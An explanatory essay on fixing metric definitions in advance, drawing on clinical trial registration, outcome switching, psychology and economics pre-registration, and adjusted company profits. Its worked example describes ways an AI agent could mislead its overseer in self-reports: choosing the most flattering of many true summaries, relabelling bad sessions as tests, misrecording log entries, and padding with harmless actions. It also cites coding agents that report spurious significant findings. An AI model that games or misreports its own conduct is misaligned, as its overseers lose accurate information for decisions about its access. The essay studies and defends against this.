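# Fixing metric definitions in advance as a defence against selective reporting by AI systems

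## How true figures can mislead, and what is fixed in advance to prevent it

Anyone who summarises a large body of data chooses what to count, over which period, for which groups, and what to leave out. Someone who makes those choices after seeing the data can pick the ones that make the results look good while keeping every figure correct. Fixing metric definitions in advance guards against this. Whoever will write the summary records the rules for computing it before the data exist, stores them where nobody can change them unnoticed, and later reports whatever results they produce. Medical researchers, psychologists, economists and accountants have all developed versions of this practice. It matters for AI because AI systems now do long stretches of work that no person watches, then summarise it for their supervisors.

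The *reporter* is the person, firm or AI system that summarises data for someone else. The *overseer* is the person or body that relies on the summary to decide, for instance, whether an AI system may keep its access to a payment system. *Selective aggregation* means choosing, after seeing the data, the true summary that gives the most favourable impression.

Selective aggregation can mislead even when every number is true and the reporter acts in good faith. *A new definition*, from the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which oversees the use of official statistics in the United Kingdom, covers such cases. It defines misleading statistics as descriptive statements that the wider evidence would not support, "despite otherwise being an accurate statement". OSR had earlier considered judging speakers by their intentions, but dropped the idea because intent is hard to establish and invites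 needless controversy. The same reasoning applies to AI systems, whose intentions are even harder to establish.

OSR examined a claim made in late 2023 by Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, that debt was falling. An upward revision to GDP had lowered the ratio of debt to GDP in the latest months, and official forecasts showed it falling between 2024–25 and 2028–29. But the ratio stood at a record 97.8% in October 2023. The truth of the claim depended on whether debt included the Bank of England, whether it was measured in cash or as a share of GDP, and whether "falling" referred to the last month, the last year or a forecast. OSR concluded that an ordinary listener would have taken the claim to mean that debt was already falling or that government decisions had lowered it, and neither was true.

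### A better headline over two worse rates

Suppose a company lets an AI agent (the reporter) operate its computer systems, and every Monday the agent sends a manager (the overseer) a report on its own conduct. Most of the agent's actions are routine, such as reading a file. Some are privileged, such as deleting records or changing another user's access. An action is unauthorised if the agent had no permission for it. The numbers in this example are invented.

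| | Last week | This week |
|---|---|---|
| Routine actions | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Unauthorised routine actions | 24 (0.30%) | 38 (0.40%) |
| Privileged actions | 2,000 | 500 |
| Unauthorised privileged actions | 80 (4%) | 25 (5%) |
| All actions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All unauthorised actions | 104 (1.04%) | 63 (0.63%) |

The agent can truthfully report either that its overall rate of unauthorised actions fell from 1.04% to 0.63%, a drop of about two fifths, or that the rate rose for both routine and privileged actions. A subgroup with its own figure, such as routine actions, is called a *stratum* (plural *strata*).

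Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The mechanism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) explains, is a weighted average. To get the overall rate, one multiplies each stratum's rate by that stratum's share of all actions and adds up the results:

- last week: 0.80 × 0.30% + 0.20 × 4% = 1.04%
- this week: 0.95 × 0.40% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.63%

The headline rate fell even though the rate in each stratum rose, because much of the weight moved to the stratum whose rate is less than a tenth of the other's. Such a reversal can happen only if the mix differs between the weeks and the two weeks' ranges of rates overlap. If this week's lowest rate had been higher than last week's highest, no change of mix could have lowered the headline rate.

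Such reversals occur in real data too. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the case fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman that put the probability of a full reversal at no more than about 3%. That low probability offers little protection when a reporter can choose how to divide the data, because each division it tries is another chance of finding a reversal.

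Applying the same weights to both weeks corrects for a shifting mix. Epidemiologists call this direct standardisation and use it to compare death rates between populations of different ages. *Age Standardization in Health Statistics* defines a standardised rate as the rate one would expect if each stratum kept its own rate but the population had the composition of a fixed standard. Klein and Schoenborn, in *Age adjustment using the 2000 projected U.S. population*, point out that the method also suits one population at two points in time, and events other than deaths. Strata can also be based on something other than age. *Direct standardization method according to Robson classification for comparison of cesarean rates* uses groups of obstetric patients. With weights of 80% routine and 20% privileged, the agent's rate for last week stays at 1.04% and its rate for this week becomes 0.80 × 0.40%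 + 0.20 × 5% = 1.32%. This is a rise of more than a quarter, whereas without standardisation the rate fell by two fifths.

Any common set of weights would show a rise here, because both strata rose. The weights matter more when strata move in opposite directions. Suppose that this week's routine rate had instead fallen to 0.20% and the privileged rate had risen to 4.4%. The 80/20 mix gives 1.04% in both weeks, a 50/50 mix gives a rise from 2.15% to 2.30%, and a 95/5 mix gives a fall from 0.485% to 0.41%. A reporter that picks the weights after seeing the rates can therefore choose the direction of the trend. US health agencies offer a precedent for fixing weights in advance. According to *New Population Standard for Age-Adjusting Death Rates*, a notice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, federal and state agencies were using at least three different sets of age weights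 when the federal health department adopted a single set in August 1998. The new set applied to deaths occurring from 1999, so nobody could have tuned it to that year's deaths. The overseer also needs to see each stratum's own rate next to the standardised one, because an unchanged 1.04% would conceal the rise in the privileged rate.

The split figures are not always the right ones. Whether to divide the data depends on what caused the mix to change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that statistics alone cannot settle this. If the manager gave the agent fewer privileged tasks, the agent deserves no credit for the change of mix, and the fair comparison is within strata. If the agent learned to do with routine actions what it used to do with privileged ones, the change of mix is part of what it achieved, and holding the mix constant would leave out a real gain. The table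 is consistent with both explanations. A manager who cares mainly about total damage may also have good reason to look at the raw count, which fell from 104 to 63. These questions of purpose and cause are better argued before anyone knows which answer favours whom.

### Chance, and how choices multiply

Chance also affects the observed rates in the example, so they can differ even if the agent's true rate did not change. A *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no real difference, here that the agent's true rate was the same in both weeks. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. They accept that when the null hypothesis is true, 5% of tests will still give a significant result, called a *false positive*. A *95% confidence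 interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

A standard comparison of two proportions, which assumes that each action is an independent event, gives p-values of about 0.27 for the rise in the routine rate and 0.32 for the rise in the privileged rate. The standardised rate rose by 0.28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.7. These results do not rule out that the agent's conduct stayed the same. The fall in the headline rate, however, has a p-value of about 0.001, so the most misleading of the four comparisons is the only significant one. The fall is significant because the mix of actions changed, and a significance test shows only whether chance could explain a difference in the chosen figure.

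The agent also has far more than four figures to choose from. Suppose it can measure unauthorised actions in four ways (all of them, only those that succeeded, only those that a person had to reverse, or all of them weighted by severity). It can use three windows: the past week, the past 30 days, or the time since the last software update. It can include or exclude actions that it repeated after an error, and it can group actions in three ways: all together, by privilege, or by department. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 summaries, and someone could defend each of them. One more yes-or-no choice makes 144. Medical data multiply just as quickly. A study that measures pain on three scales at four points in time, an example in Cochrane's *Bias due to selective inclusion and reporting of outcomes and analyses*, yields twelve results for a single symptom. (Cochrane is an organisation that publishes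 systematic reviews of health research.)

Running more tests raises the chance of at least one false positive. If each of k independent tests has probability a of a false positive, all of them avoid one with probability (1 − a)^k, so the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − a)^k. At the 5% level, this is 64% for 20 independent tests and would be over 97% for 72.

Summaries of a single log draw on the same events, so they are not independent and the true figure is smaller. A fluke that distorts one summary tends to distort others, so false positives cluster in the same samples. In the extreme case of 72 copies of one test, the probability of a false positive is still 5%. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, estimated the effect by simulating experiments in which no real difference existed. They tested two outcome measures with a correlation of 0.5, and then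 the average of the two. At least one of these tests gave a false positive in 9.5% of samples, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. The rate rose to 60.7% when different kinds of choices were combined, so that a simulated researcher could also add ten observations per group, control for gender and drop one of three experimental conditions.

Simmons and colleagues then demonstrated the point on people. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental tune and gave their dates of birth. The published analysis showed that the Beatles song had made its listeners nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The researchers got this result from real participants and legitimate statistics by using the same sort of flexibility they had simulated.

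In research on AI, the number of *specifications*, meaning complete, defensible sets of analysis choices, can be much larger. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) examined whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to make estimates closer to a number one has just seen. Nine models, three system prompts, three distances of the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers made 2,430 specifications. Across these, the anchoring index ranged from below 0 to above 1, compared with a typical human range of 0.3 to 0.6, so a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. Each additional run takes seconds and costs pennies. An AI reporter can search 72 summaries of its own log at least as quickly and cheaply. In *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), AI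 coding agents asked for a compelling finding in data without real effects reported a significant one 54% to 98% of the time.

More data would solve only part of the problem. With a hundred times as many actions, the chance differences among the 72 summaries would nearly disappear, but the headline figure would still fall to 0.63% while the figures for both strata rose, because these figures measure different things. A defence therefore has to address the choice of which summary to report.

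### What a commitment contains

The full *metric definition* of a figure covers what is counted, out of what total, over which period and with which exclusions. The table separates these because a reporter can exploit each one alone. A *commitment* is a record of these choices that the reporter or the overseer makes before the data exist, and that nobody can change without detection. A *pre-registration* is a commitment that its maker files with a dated public or third-party register. Vaccaro cites early evidence that pre-registered studies report smaller effects and more null results than others.

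| Part | Entry in the example | What the agent could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Metric definition: what counts | Every logged action outside the written permission list, successful or not | Count only the actions that succeeded |
| Denominator | All logged actions in the same stratum | Divide the 25 privileged violations by all 10,000 actions: 0.25%, down from 0.80% |
| Strata | Routine and privileged, by a list that the manager keeps, with weights of 80/20 | Report only the pooled 0.63% |
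| Window | Monday 00:00 to Sunday 24:00, every week | Start the week on Tuesday after a bad Monday |
| Exclusions | None | Relabel a session of 100 privileged actions, 10 of them unauthorised, as a test: 3.75% instead of 5% |
| Threshold: a value that triggers a stated consequence | At a privileged rate of 4.5% or more, the manager suspends privileged access | Argue afterwards that 5% is tolerable |
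| Verdict rule: how figures become a conclusion | "Improved" or "worsened" only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in the standardised rate excludes zero; otherwise "no change shown" | Write "broadly improving" |
| Report template: fields to fill in whatever the results | Counts and rates for both strata, the standardised rate with its interval, the threshold result, the verdict | Leave out the privileged row |
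| Date | Before the week's first action | Write the rules on Sunday night |
| Custodian | A colleague of the manager who keeps every version where the agent cannot edit it | Replace the rules without trace |

Under these entries, the agent can write only one report this week. It gives a routine rate of 0.40%, a privileged rate of 5%, and a standardised rate of 1.32% against 1.04%, with the verdict "no change shown". The manager suspends privileged access because 5% is above the threshold. The manager may find that harsh, since the privileged rate is based on 25 events and its confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 7%. A threshold that allows for chance would be reasonable, but the manager should introduce it before the next week begins.

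An entry must be exact to prevent selective reporting. Cochrane's handbook for reviewers gives the example of a trial whose registry record lists "pain" as an outcome without the scale, the time point or the form of the result, so the researchers could still choose all of these after seeing the data. "Safety incidents" would be an equally loose entry for the agent. Whether public statistics support a claim can also depend on one undefined word. The UK Prime Minister claimed to have cleared the asylum backlog, though 98,345 applications were awaiting an initial decision on 31 December 2023. OSR explains that his claim had support only if "backlog" meant the older "legacy" cases and some form of initial review counted as clearing them.

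Exclusions are easy to overlook because each seems routine. In about 30 psychology articles, Simmons and colleagues found researchers discarding reaction times as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other rules. Because none of these cut-offs is wrong, any of them can be used to justify dropping inconvenient data. Simmons and colleagues propose that authors who drop observations must also report the result with those observations included, and a reporting template can require the same of an agent. Both the start and the end of the measurement window also need to be set in advance. In one of their simulations, a researcher who started with 10 observations per group, tested after every further one, and stopped on reaching significance or 50 observations got a false positive 22% of the time. An agent that can choose when to report has the same advantage.

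The date on which definitions are fixed is the part most open to abuse. Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments on AI agents in which researchers name the exact model version, copy the prompts word for word, state the primary outcome, test, decision rule and exclusions, and attest that data collection has not begun. One objection is that a researcher can explore widely, find what works, and only then register it. In response, Vaccaro adds a field for the history of pilot tests, but admits that a dishonest researcher can still lie, though at greater risk of exposure.

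The objection is weaker against the weekly report, because the agent cannot generate next week's log in advance. It could still try all 72 summaries on last week's log and propose the most flattering one. If that summary looked good by luck, the luck will probably not repeat. But if it looked good because its rule is lenient, for example because it counts only violations that a person had to reverse, it will look good next week too. Fixing the definition in advance does not protect against a lenient rule, which is a reason for the overseer to have the final say over the entries.

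### What fixing the rule achieves

A reporter with no prior commitment looks at the data and reports whichever defensible summary looks best. If it must instead apply a rule chosen before the data existed, nothing it learns from the data can change which summary the overseer receives.

The usual guarantee behind a p-value also depends on choosing the analysis without reference to the data. Under that condition, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value falls at or below a level a is at most a. Gunsilius and colleagues describe an AI agent as a mapping from the data to an analysis, and point out that the guarantee may fail when the analysis is chosen this way. In their illustration, an agent studying a minimum wage looks at the effects on teenagers and on adults, then reports the group with the larger effect. This can happen even if the agent isn't seeking a favourable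 result, as long as it inspects the data and revises its analysis. They add that specifying the analysis fully in advance would remove the problem, but also much of the flexibility that makes such agents useful.

The rule f can produce more than one number. Vaccaro suggests that researchers can commit to a set of specifications and a rule for combining them, in reply to some critics' objection that any single specification is arbitrary. For example, f could require the agent to compute all 72 summaries every week and report the median and the worst. This takes an AI system very little computation and makes the result depend less on any one debatable choice.

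A commitment removes the choice among summaries, but it does not make f a good measure or the data true. A rule that counts every unauthorised action equally gives the same weight to opening the wrong folder and to deleting a customer database, however early it was written. If the agent writes its own log, it can record privileged actions as routine, and f will then be calculated from false entries. Even with an accurate log and the rule applied exactly as written, the agent can lower its routine rate by performing more harmless routine actions. With 5,000 more this week, the rate would have been 38 out of 14,500, or 0.26%, which is below last week's 0.30%.

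## Registered outcomes in clinical trials, psychology and economics

Clinical researchers adopted pre-registration well before psychologists and economists did, so medicine has the most evidence on whether people stick to what they registered. Like the AI agent's weekly report, a trial produces far more figures than a headline can include, and the people choosing among them usually hope for a particular answer.

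### How trial registration works

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and compare how they fare. They may record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and quality of life, each at several points in time. The *primary outcome* is the measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. They also use it to set the size of the trial, by calculating how many patients they need to detect a worthwhile difference in it. The other measurements they plan to report are *secondary outcomes*.

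Before enrolling the first patient in a clinical trial, researchers enter the outcomes they plan to study in a public register, with the measure and time point for each. The best-known register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries, according to Vaccaro. It keeps old versions when researchers edit an entry, so a reader can compare the published paper with the plan registered before the trial began.

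In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include leading medical journals, announced that those members would no longer consider unregistered trials. A separate guideline for trial papers, called CONSORT, requires authors to report every planned outcome, state how and when they measured it, and declare any change made after the trial started, with reasons. Under CONSORT, the same measurement at two time points counts as two outcomes. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, counted 585 journals that endorse the guideline.

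*Outcome switching* means departing from the registered outcomes without declaring it. According to *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, researchers can do this by omitting a registered primary outcome, adding an unregistered one, swapping a primary outcome with a secondary one, or changing the time of assessment.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

The most striking figures in favour of registration come from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They found 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease in adults, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). A trial counted as large if its direct costs were above $500,000 a year. Kaplan and Irvin recalculated each result in the same way and counted a trial as null if the 95% confidence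 interval for the relative risk (the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group) included 1.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Paper identified a primary outcome | 23 | 25 |
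| Comparison with a placebo | 18 | 16 |

A fall from 57% to 8% is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0005). Kaplan and Irvin also looked at what the later trials could have reported under looser rules. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If investigators had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their actual primary outcome. That is almost the same as the rate before 2000.

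This calculation shows how much opportunity for selective reporting a large trial offers, but not whether the earlier investigators took it. A before-and-after comparison cannot show that either, because every later trial was registered before publication and no earlier one was. Anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same table.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several explanations for the fall in positive results. New drugs might have faced tougher competition, but the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed. Industry funding would be expected to produce more positive results, yet 23 of the 25 later trials had industry support. Greater precision should have helped trials detect real effects more often. Kaplan and Irvin could less easily dismiss two other changes. Ordinary cardiac care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute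 had become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin therefore describe an association and say that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was entered in the register before publication, a weaker condition than registration before enrolment. According to their list, 18 of the 25 later trials began receiving funding before 2000, and so before ClinicalTrials.gov existed. Internal protocols may have fixed these trials' outcome measures from the start, in which case registration only made existing commitments public.

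Large trials in general often find no significant benefit. Of 120 very large trials in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The heart institute's 8% is lower still, so something besides registration may have reduced it, or 25 trials may be too few to give a stable percentage. A fairer test would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years, although the researchers who register might also be more careful.

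### Sixty-seven trials in five journals

Registration lets readers check a paper against its plan. Goldacre and Drysdale's group at the University of Oxford did this for every trial published over six weeks in late 2015 in five leading medical journals, all listed as endorsing CONSORT. The group also wanted to see how the journals would respond. For each trial, they looked for a protocol (the full plan of the trial) dated before the trial began, and used the register entry if they found none. They then traced every outcome from the plan to the paper, and counted a change as correct reporting if the authors had declared it.

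Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. The researchers had planned 97 primary outcomes, and the papers correctly reported 74 of them as primary. Nineteen did not appear in any form. Secondary outcomes were omitted more often, with 367 of 818 missing. The papers also included 365 new outcomes without labelling them as new.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes | Letters sent | Letters published |
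|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 32 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 53 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 192 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 63 | 20 | 0 |

The group sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. Editors published 23, some only as online comments. Those in *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to appear. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction of its outcomes.

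A company defending an AI system's report could offer most of the editors' explanations. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* pleaded lack of space, but the papers left out 367 secondary outcomes and added 365 new ones, so they evidently had room for about as many as their authors had planned. The *New England Journal* also argued that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registration and protocol. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours per trial to do so, and for 38 of the 67 trials they could find no public protocol from before the trial began. *JAMA* regarded inaccurate register entries as mainly a problem for the people who run the registers. The editors of *Annals* considered protocols more reliable than registers, but none of their five trials had a public protocol from before the start, so readers would have had to trust the editors.

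Authors replied more readily than editors. A companion paper by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), also titled *COMPare*, analysed replies from 20 teams to the 23 published letters and found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all of the replies. Some authors wrote that they had not meant to manipulate anything, or that the changes did not affect the main result. Both claims may well be true, but a reader cannot verify either from the trial report.

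One team made the better argument that it had fixed its outcomes before "unblinding", when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. Until then they cannot tell which outcome favours the drug, so a plan completed late can still prevent some selection. This protection works only if the blinding held, and some trials have no blinding because, for example, patients know they are receiving therapy from a computer. CONSORT avoids the problem by having authors declare every change to outcomes made after the trial starts.

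It is harder to say how much of this switching is self-serving. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge motives or medical consequences. They cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, eight of which had checked the direction of the changes. In those eight, switching favoured significant results in half the trials. Carelessness and confusion could account for much of the rest. One trial in Goldacre and colleagues' sample had three different sets of planned outcomes, spread over two registers and a protocol from the same period, so the trialists could have reported any of the three and pointed to a plan that matched.

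### One outcome from register to paper

The trial that received the correction shows how a discrepancy arises even when the authors have little to gain from it. REEACT, run from the University of York, tested whether computer programs that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy help people with depression when added to ordinary care from a general practitioner (GP). Researchers entered it in the public register ISRCTN in August 2007 as *The Randomised Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Acceptability of Computerised Therapy*. Readers can compare that entry with the published paper, Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care*.

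| | Register, before enrolment | Paper, November 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary measure | PHQ-9 questionnaire and an "ICD-10 depression score" | PHQ-9 questionnaire only |
| Form of the result | Not stated | Share of patients scoring below 10 |
| Time point | Four months | Four months |
| Quality of life on the EQ-5D scale | Secondary outcome at 4, 12 and 24 months | No results |
| Comparison | Antidepressants; from October 2008, usual GP care | Usual GP care |

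The last row shows a well-handled change. In October 2008, before enrolment, the researchers replaced the comparison group, marked the new text with its date and left the old text in place. They made no such entry for the primary outcome, and the register continued to list both measures.

The register entry also did not specify how PHQ-9 scores would be turned into a result. Scores run from 0 to 27, so there are 27 places to draw a line between "improved" and "not improved". A researcher could also compare average scores, or average changes since the start, so "PHQ-9 at four months" permits at least 29 different results. Drysdale (2016), in *REEACT in the BMJ*, points out that each cut-off in effect creates a new outcome. The choice of 10 was unsurprising, since it is a standard cut-off for depression and the register already named it as the minimum score for joining the trial. However, the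 entry did not commit anyone to using it for the result.

Drysdale and two colleagues wrote to the *BMJ* on 17 December 2015, and the journal published the exchange under the paper (2015–16). The authors first replied that there was "no inconsistency" between their report and their protocol, but the protocol they cited was dated December 2012, three years after data collection had begun. They also pointed to a separate report for the trial's funder, published a few weeks after the paper. Drysdale's group answered that very few readers would know that such documents might exist.

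In January 2016 a correction in the BMJ, under the same title as the paper (2016), stated that the researchers had reduced the primary outcome to the PHQ-9 before the trial started. If so, nobody chose it after seeing results. In a final reply two days later, the researchers accepted that "by rule" they had not been entirely transparent, but disputed that "outcome switching" was a fair name for it. They added that the funder's report had a chapter on changes of plan, and that an email would have cleared up the matter. The editors conceded that they should have caught the discrepancy during review.

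The switch did not make the treatment look effective, since the trial found no benefit from either program at four months. The odds ratio against usual care was 1.19 for one (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.88) and 0.98 for the other (0.62 to 1.56), where 1 means no difference. REEACT also scored better than most trials in the sample. Yet a reader with only the paper and the register could not have distinguished this harmless change from a self-serving one. It took several letters and a correction to resolve the question, which a dated entry in the register in 2009 would have settled.

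### Which version of the plan counts

Discrepancies between registered and published outcomes are common. *Discrepancy review* cites meta-analyses of more than 6,000 publications, mostly in medicine, which estimated that 29% to 37% of registered studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% in a secondary one. Individual samples vary widely. In Germany, Thiele and Hirschfeld (2023), in *An observational study on the adherence to study registrations*, traced 115 published articles to their register entries and found discrepancies in 26% of studies. Stronger registration rules did not bring an obvious improvement. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* found that the median share of trials with a changed primary outcome was 38% across eight studies restricted to trials published after 2007, when US law expanded the duty to register.

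Newer research has begun to track changes to the register entries themselves. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* followed 122 trials from their first register entry to their last, and then to the published paper. The primary outcome changed in 87 trials (71%) between the first and last entries, but in only 9 (7%) between the last entry and the paper. Comparing the papers only with the last entries would therefore miss the changes made earlier in the register.

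Many of the 87 changes may have been sensible, since doctors were still learning about a new disease. It matters whether the researchers made a change before or after seeing relevant data, and readers cannot tell this from the final version alone. Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, therefore compared the earliest and latest versions of 54 register entries, then checked whether the papers disclosed the changes. The custodian in the weekly-report example keeps every version of the rules for the same reason.

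A trial's paper can match the register on the primary outcome and still depart from the rest of the plan. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* found that the primary outcome differed between the final register entry and the paper in 8 of 45 trials, the secondary outcomes in 30, and the criteria for excluding patients in 35. Some of the differences in exclusions may arise only because papers summarise the criteria briefly. But exclusions can change a headline figure, as the example of the agent's relabelled test session showed.

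### Psychology and economics

Psychologists turned to pre-registration after discovering that many of their published findings could not be replicated. In 2015 a collaboration of researchers repeated 100 published studies. According to Vaccaro, 97% of the originals had reported significant effects, but only 36% of the repetitions did, and the effects in the repetitions were on average about half as large. Researchers have since registered more than 100,000 public plans on the Open Science Framework, a free online service.

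Registering a plan does not ensure that anyone reads it. In a *Registered Report*, journal reviewers assess the question, methods and planned analysis before the researchers collect data. The reviewers can demand changes, and if they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the researchers follow the plan. Once the data are in, reviewers compare the finished paper with the plan the journal accepted. This removes the reward for a positive result and much of the opportunity to produce one by changing the analysis.

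In 2021, Scheel and colleagues compared Registered Reports with ordinary psychology papers and found that the Registered Reports were far less likely to support the first hypothesis tested. We would expect this difference if many of the positive results in ordinary papers came from selection by authors and journals. But researchers may also choose the format for riskier ideas, or to repeat findings they already doubt, so the difference is not a clean measure of that selection. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the fixed plan from that of the journal's promise to publish.

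An entry in an economics register may give little more than the intervention, the main outcomes and the dates. A *pre-analysis plan* also sets out how the researchers will construct each variable, which statistical model they will use, which subgroups they will examine and how they will handle extreme values. Brodeur and colleagues examined the test results of randomised experiments in leading economics journals for signs of selective reporting, such as a surplus of results that only just reach significance. Registration by itself made no meaningful difference, but studies with a complete pre-analysis plan showed less sign of selection.

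Researchers chose whether to write such a plan, so part of the difference may come from the kind of researcher who does. But the number of options left open would also lead one to expect this finding. Researchers who register only "household income" can still use income per person or per household, for the last month or the last year, and with or without the richest 1%. That makes eight versions of the outcome, and reporting any of them would be consistent with the register.

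Vague plans can also lower the measured rate of deviation, because a checker can only find a deviation from something the plan specified. The REEACT entry would have produced one more discrepancy if it had named an average PHQ-9 score, and one fewer if it had promised only to measure "depression". Deviation rates are therefore weak evidence of quality unless one also knows how precise the plans were. Goldacre and colleagues suggest that papers should openly note when the original outcomes were too imprecise to check, because imprecise outcomes carry a similar risk of bias to undeclared switches.

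Detailed plans do not ensure compliance either. Claesen and colleagues compared early pre-registered papers in *Psychological Science*, a leading journal, with their plans, and found that departures were common and that authors seldom disclosed them in full. The later paper *Discrepancy review* reports that undisclosed discrepancies are common in the sample sizes, exclusions and statistical analyses of psychology studies, and in the hypotheses of economics studies. It tested a remedy in which someone compares the registration with the manuscript during peer review, when authors can still correct or explain discrepancies.

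Economics has an older example of a rule that authors could ignore. The *Journal of Money, Credit, and Banking* required authors to deposit their data, but the journal could have learned at any time, by counting the entries in its archive, that many did not. Researchers who checked the archive found entries for only 68 of the 266 articles that should have had one, about a quarter (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025, in *Reproducibility*).

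Checking can take less work than it took the Oxford group, which had to be certain of every discrepancy before accusing anyone in print. A journal can send the authors a list of apparent mismatches and ask them to explain each one before it accepts the paper. An overseer who receives reports from an AI system is in a similar position, since it can refuse a report that does not match the commitment, whereas outside critics can only write letters.

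### The objection that plans stifle discovery

The editors of *Annals* also objected on principle. They wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". In their experience, planned outcomes and methods sometimes turn out to be poor or wrong, and they thought the Oxford group treated every change as bad science. Research would suffer if researchers couldn't act on what they learned during a study.

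One trial in the sample supports the editors' point. Its researchers had planned to compare how long patients stayed in hospital. But patients who die early also have short stays, so a treatment that killed people could appear to speed up discharge. The researchers instead reported length of stay among survivors and days until death separately, which was a better analysis. CONSORT would have allowed the change if the paper had included a sentence explaining it, but the researchers left that out.

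Researchers may analyse their data however they like after carrying out the registered plan, as long as they label the extra results *exploratory*, meaning that the data suggested the idea. Readers then know that the usual guarantee behind a p-value does not cover these results. A researcher who checks 40 subgroups and finds one in which the drug seems to work has a hypothesis to test in new patients.

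Kaplan and Irvin's trials suggest that this arrangement still lets researchers report unplanned findings. Researchers published the significant benefits that 12 registered trials found on other cardiovascular measures, but registration prevented those results from replacing the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin's list also includes the Coronary Drug Project, an early trial that found no significant reduction in deaths over its planned follow-up. A later follow-up, outside the original design, found a significant reduction with the drug niacin. Doctors would want to know both results, and that only the first came from the original plan.

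Pre-registration has drawbacks. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers associated it with more stress and longer projects, though on the whole they recommended it. A plan also cannot list a drug's unforeseen side effects. A detailed plan may be pointless for a study that is openly exploratory from the start, because the study's purpose is to find out what would be worth measuring.

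A more serious weakness is that researchers rarely apply the label. In the Oxford sample, they declared only about 14% of the outcomes they added after the plan as new. Readers would have taken the others for planned tests. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after writing its protocol and declared both in the paper. To make such declarations routine in experiments on AI agents, Vaccaro would have researchers sort their analyses into confirmatory and exploratory before they begin. An overseer with that list can treat any result not on it as exploratory, whether or not the reporter has labelled it.

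## Company accounts and investment returns: standard totals and rules for changing a measure

A clinical trial ends, but a company keeps reporting results every quarter, and as its business changes it may have good reason to add or change a measure. Accounting regulators have had to decide how far a company may do this and what it must give readers who want to compare this year with last.

### Why companies publish a second profit figure

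Accounting standards fix how a company calculates its profit. American companies follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), and companies in many other countries follow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes. Many companies also publish an "adjusted" profit, which leaves out items that managers consider unrepresentative. In the United States this is called a *non-GAAP* measure. Companies often exclude restructuring costs (such as the cost of closing a factory), impairment losses (write-downs of assets that have lost value), amortisation (the cost of something like a patent, spread over its useful life) and pay in the company's own shares.

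Adjusted profit can be useful. If a company normally earns 100 a year and spends 60 once on closing a factory, its reported profit of 40 is a poor guide to next year. *A Rating System to Evaluate Non-GAAP Exclusion Quality* (Dechow, Loh and Wang, 2023) gives further reasons why the practice has spread. Accounting rules treat research spending as an immediate cost, although it may bring in money for years, so standard profit describes technology companies less well than manufacturers. Investors also come to expect an adjusted figure once a company publishes one. Half of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index reported adjusted earnings in 2003, and close to 80% did by 2020.

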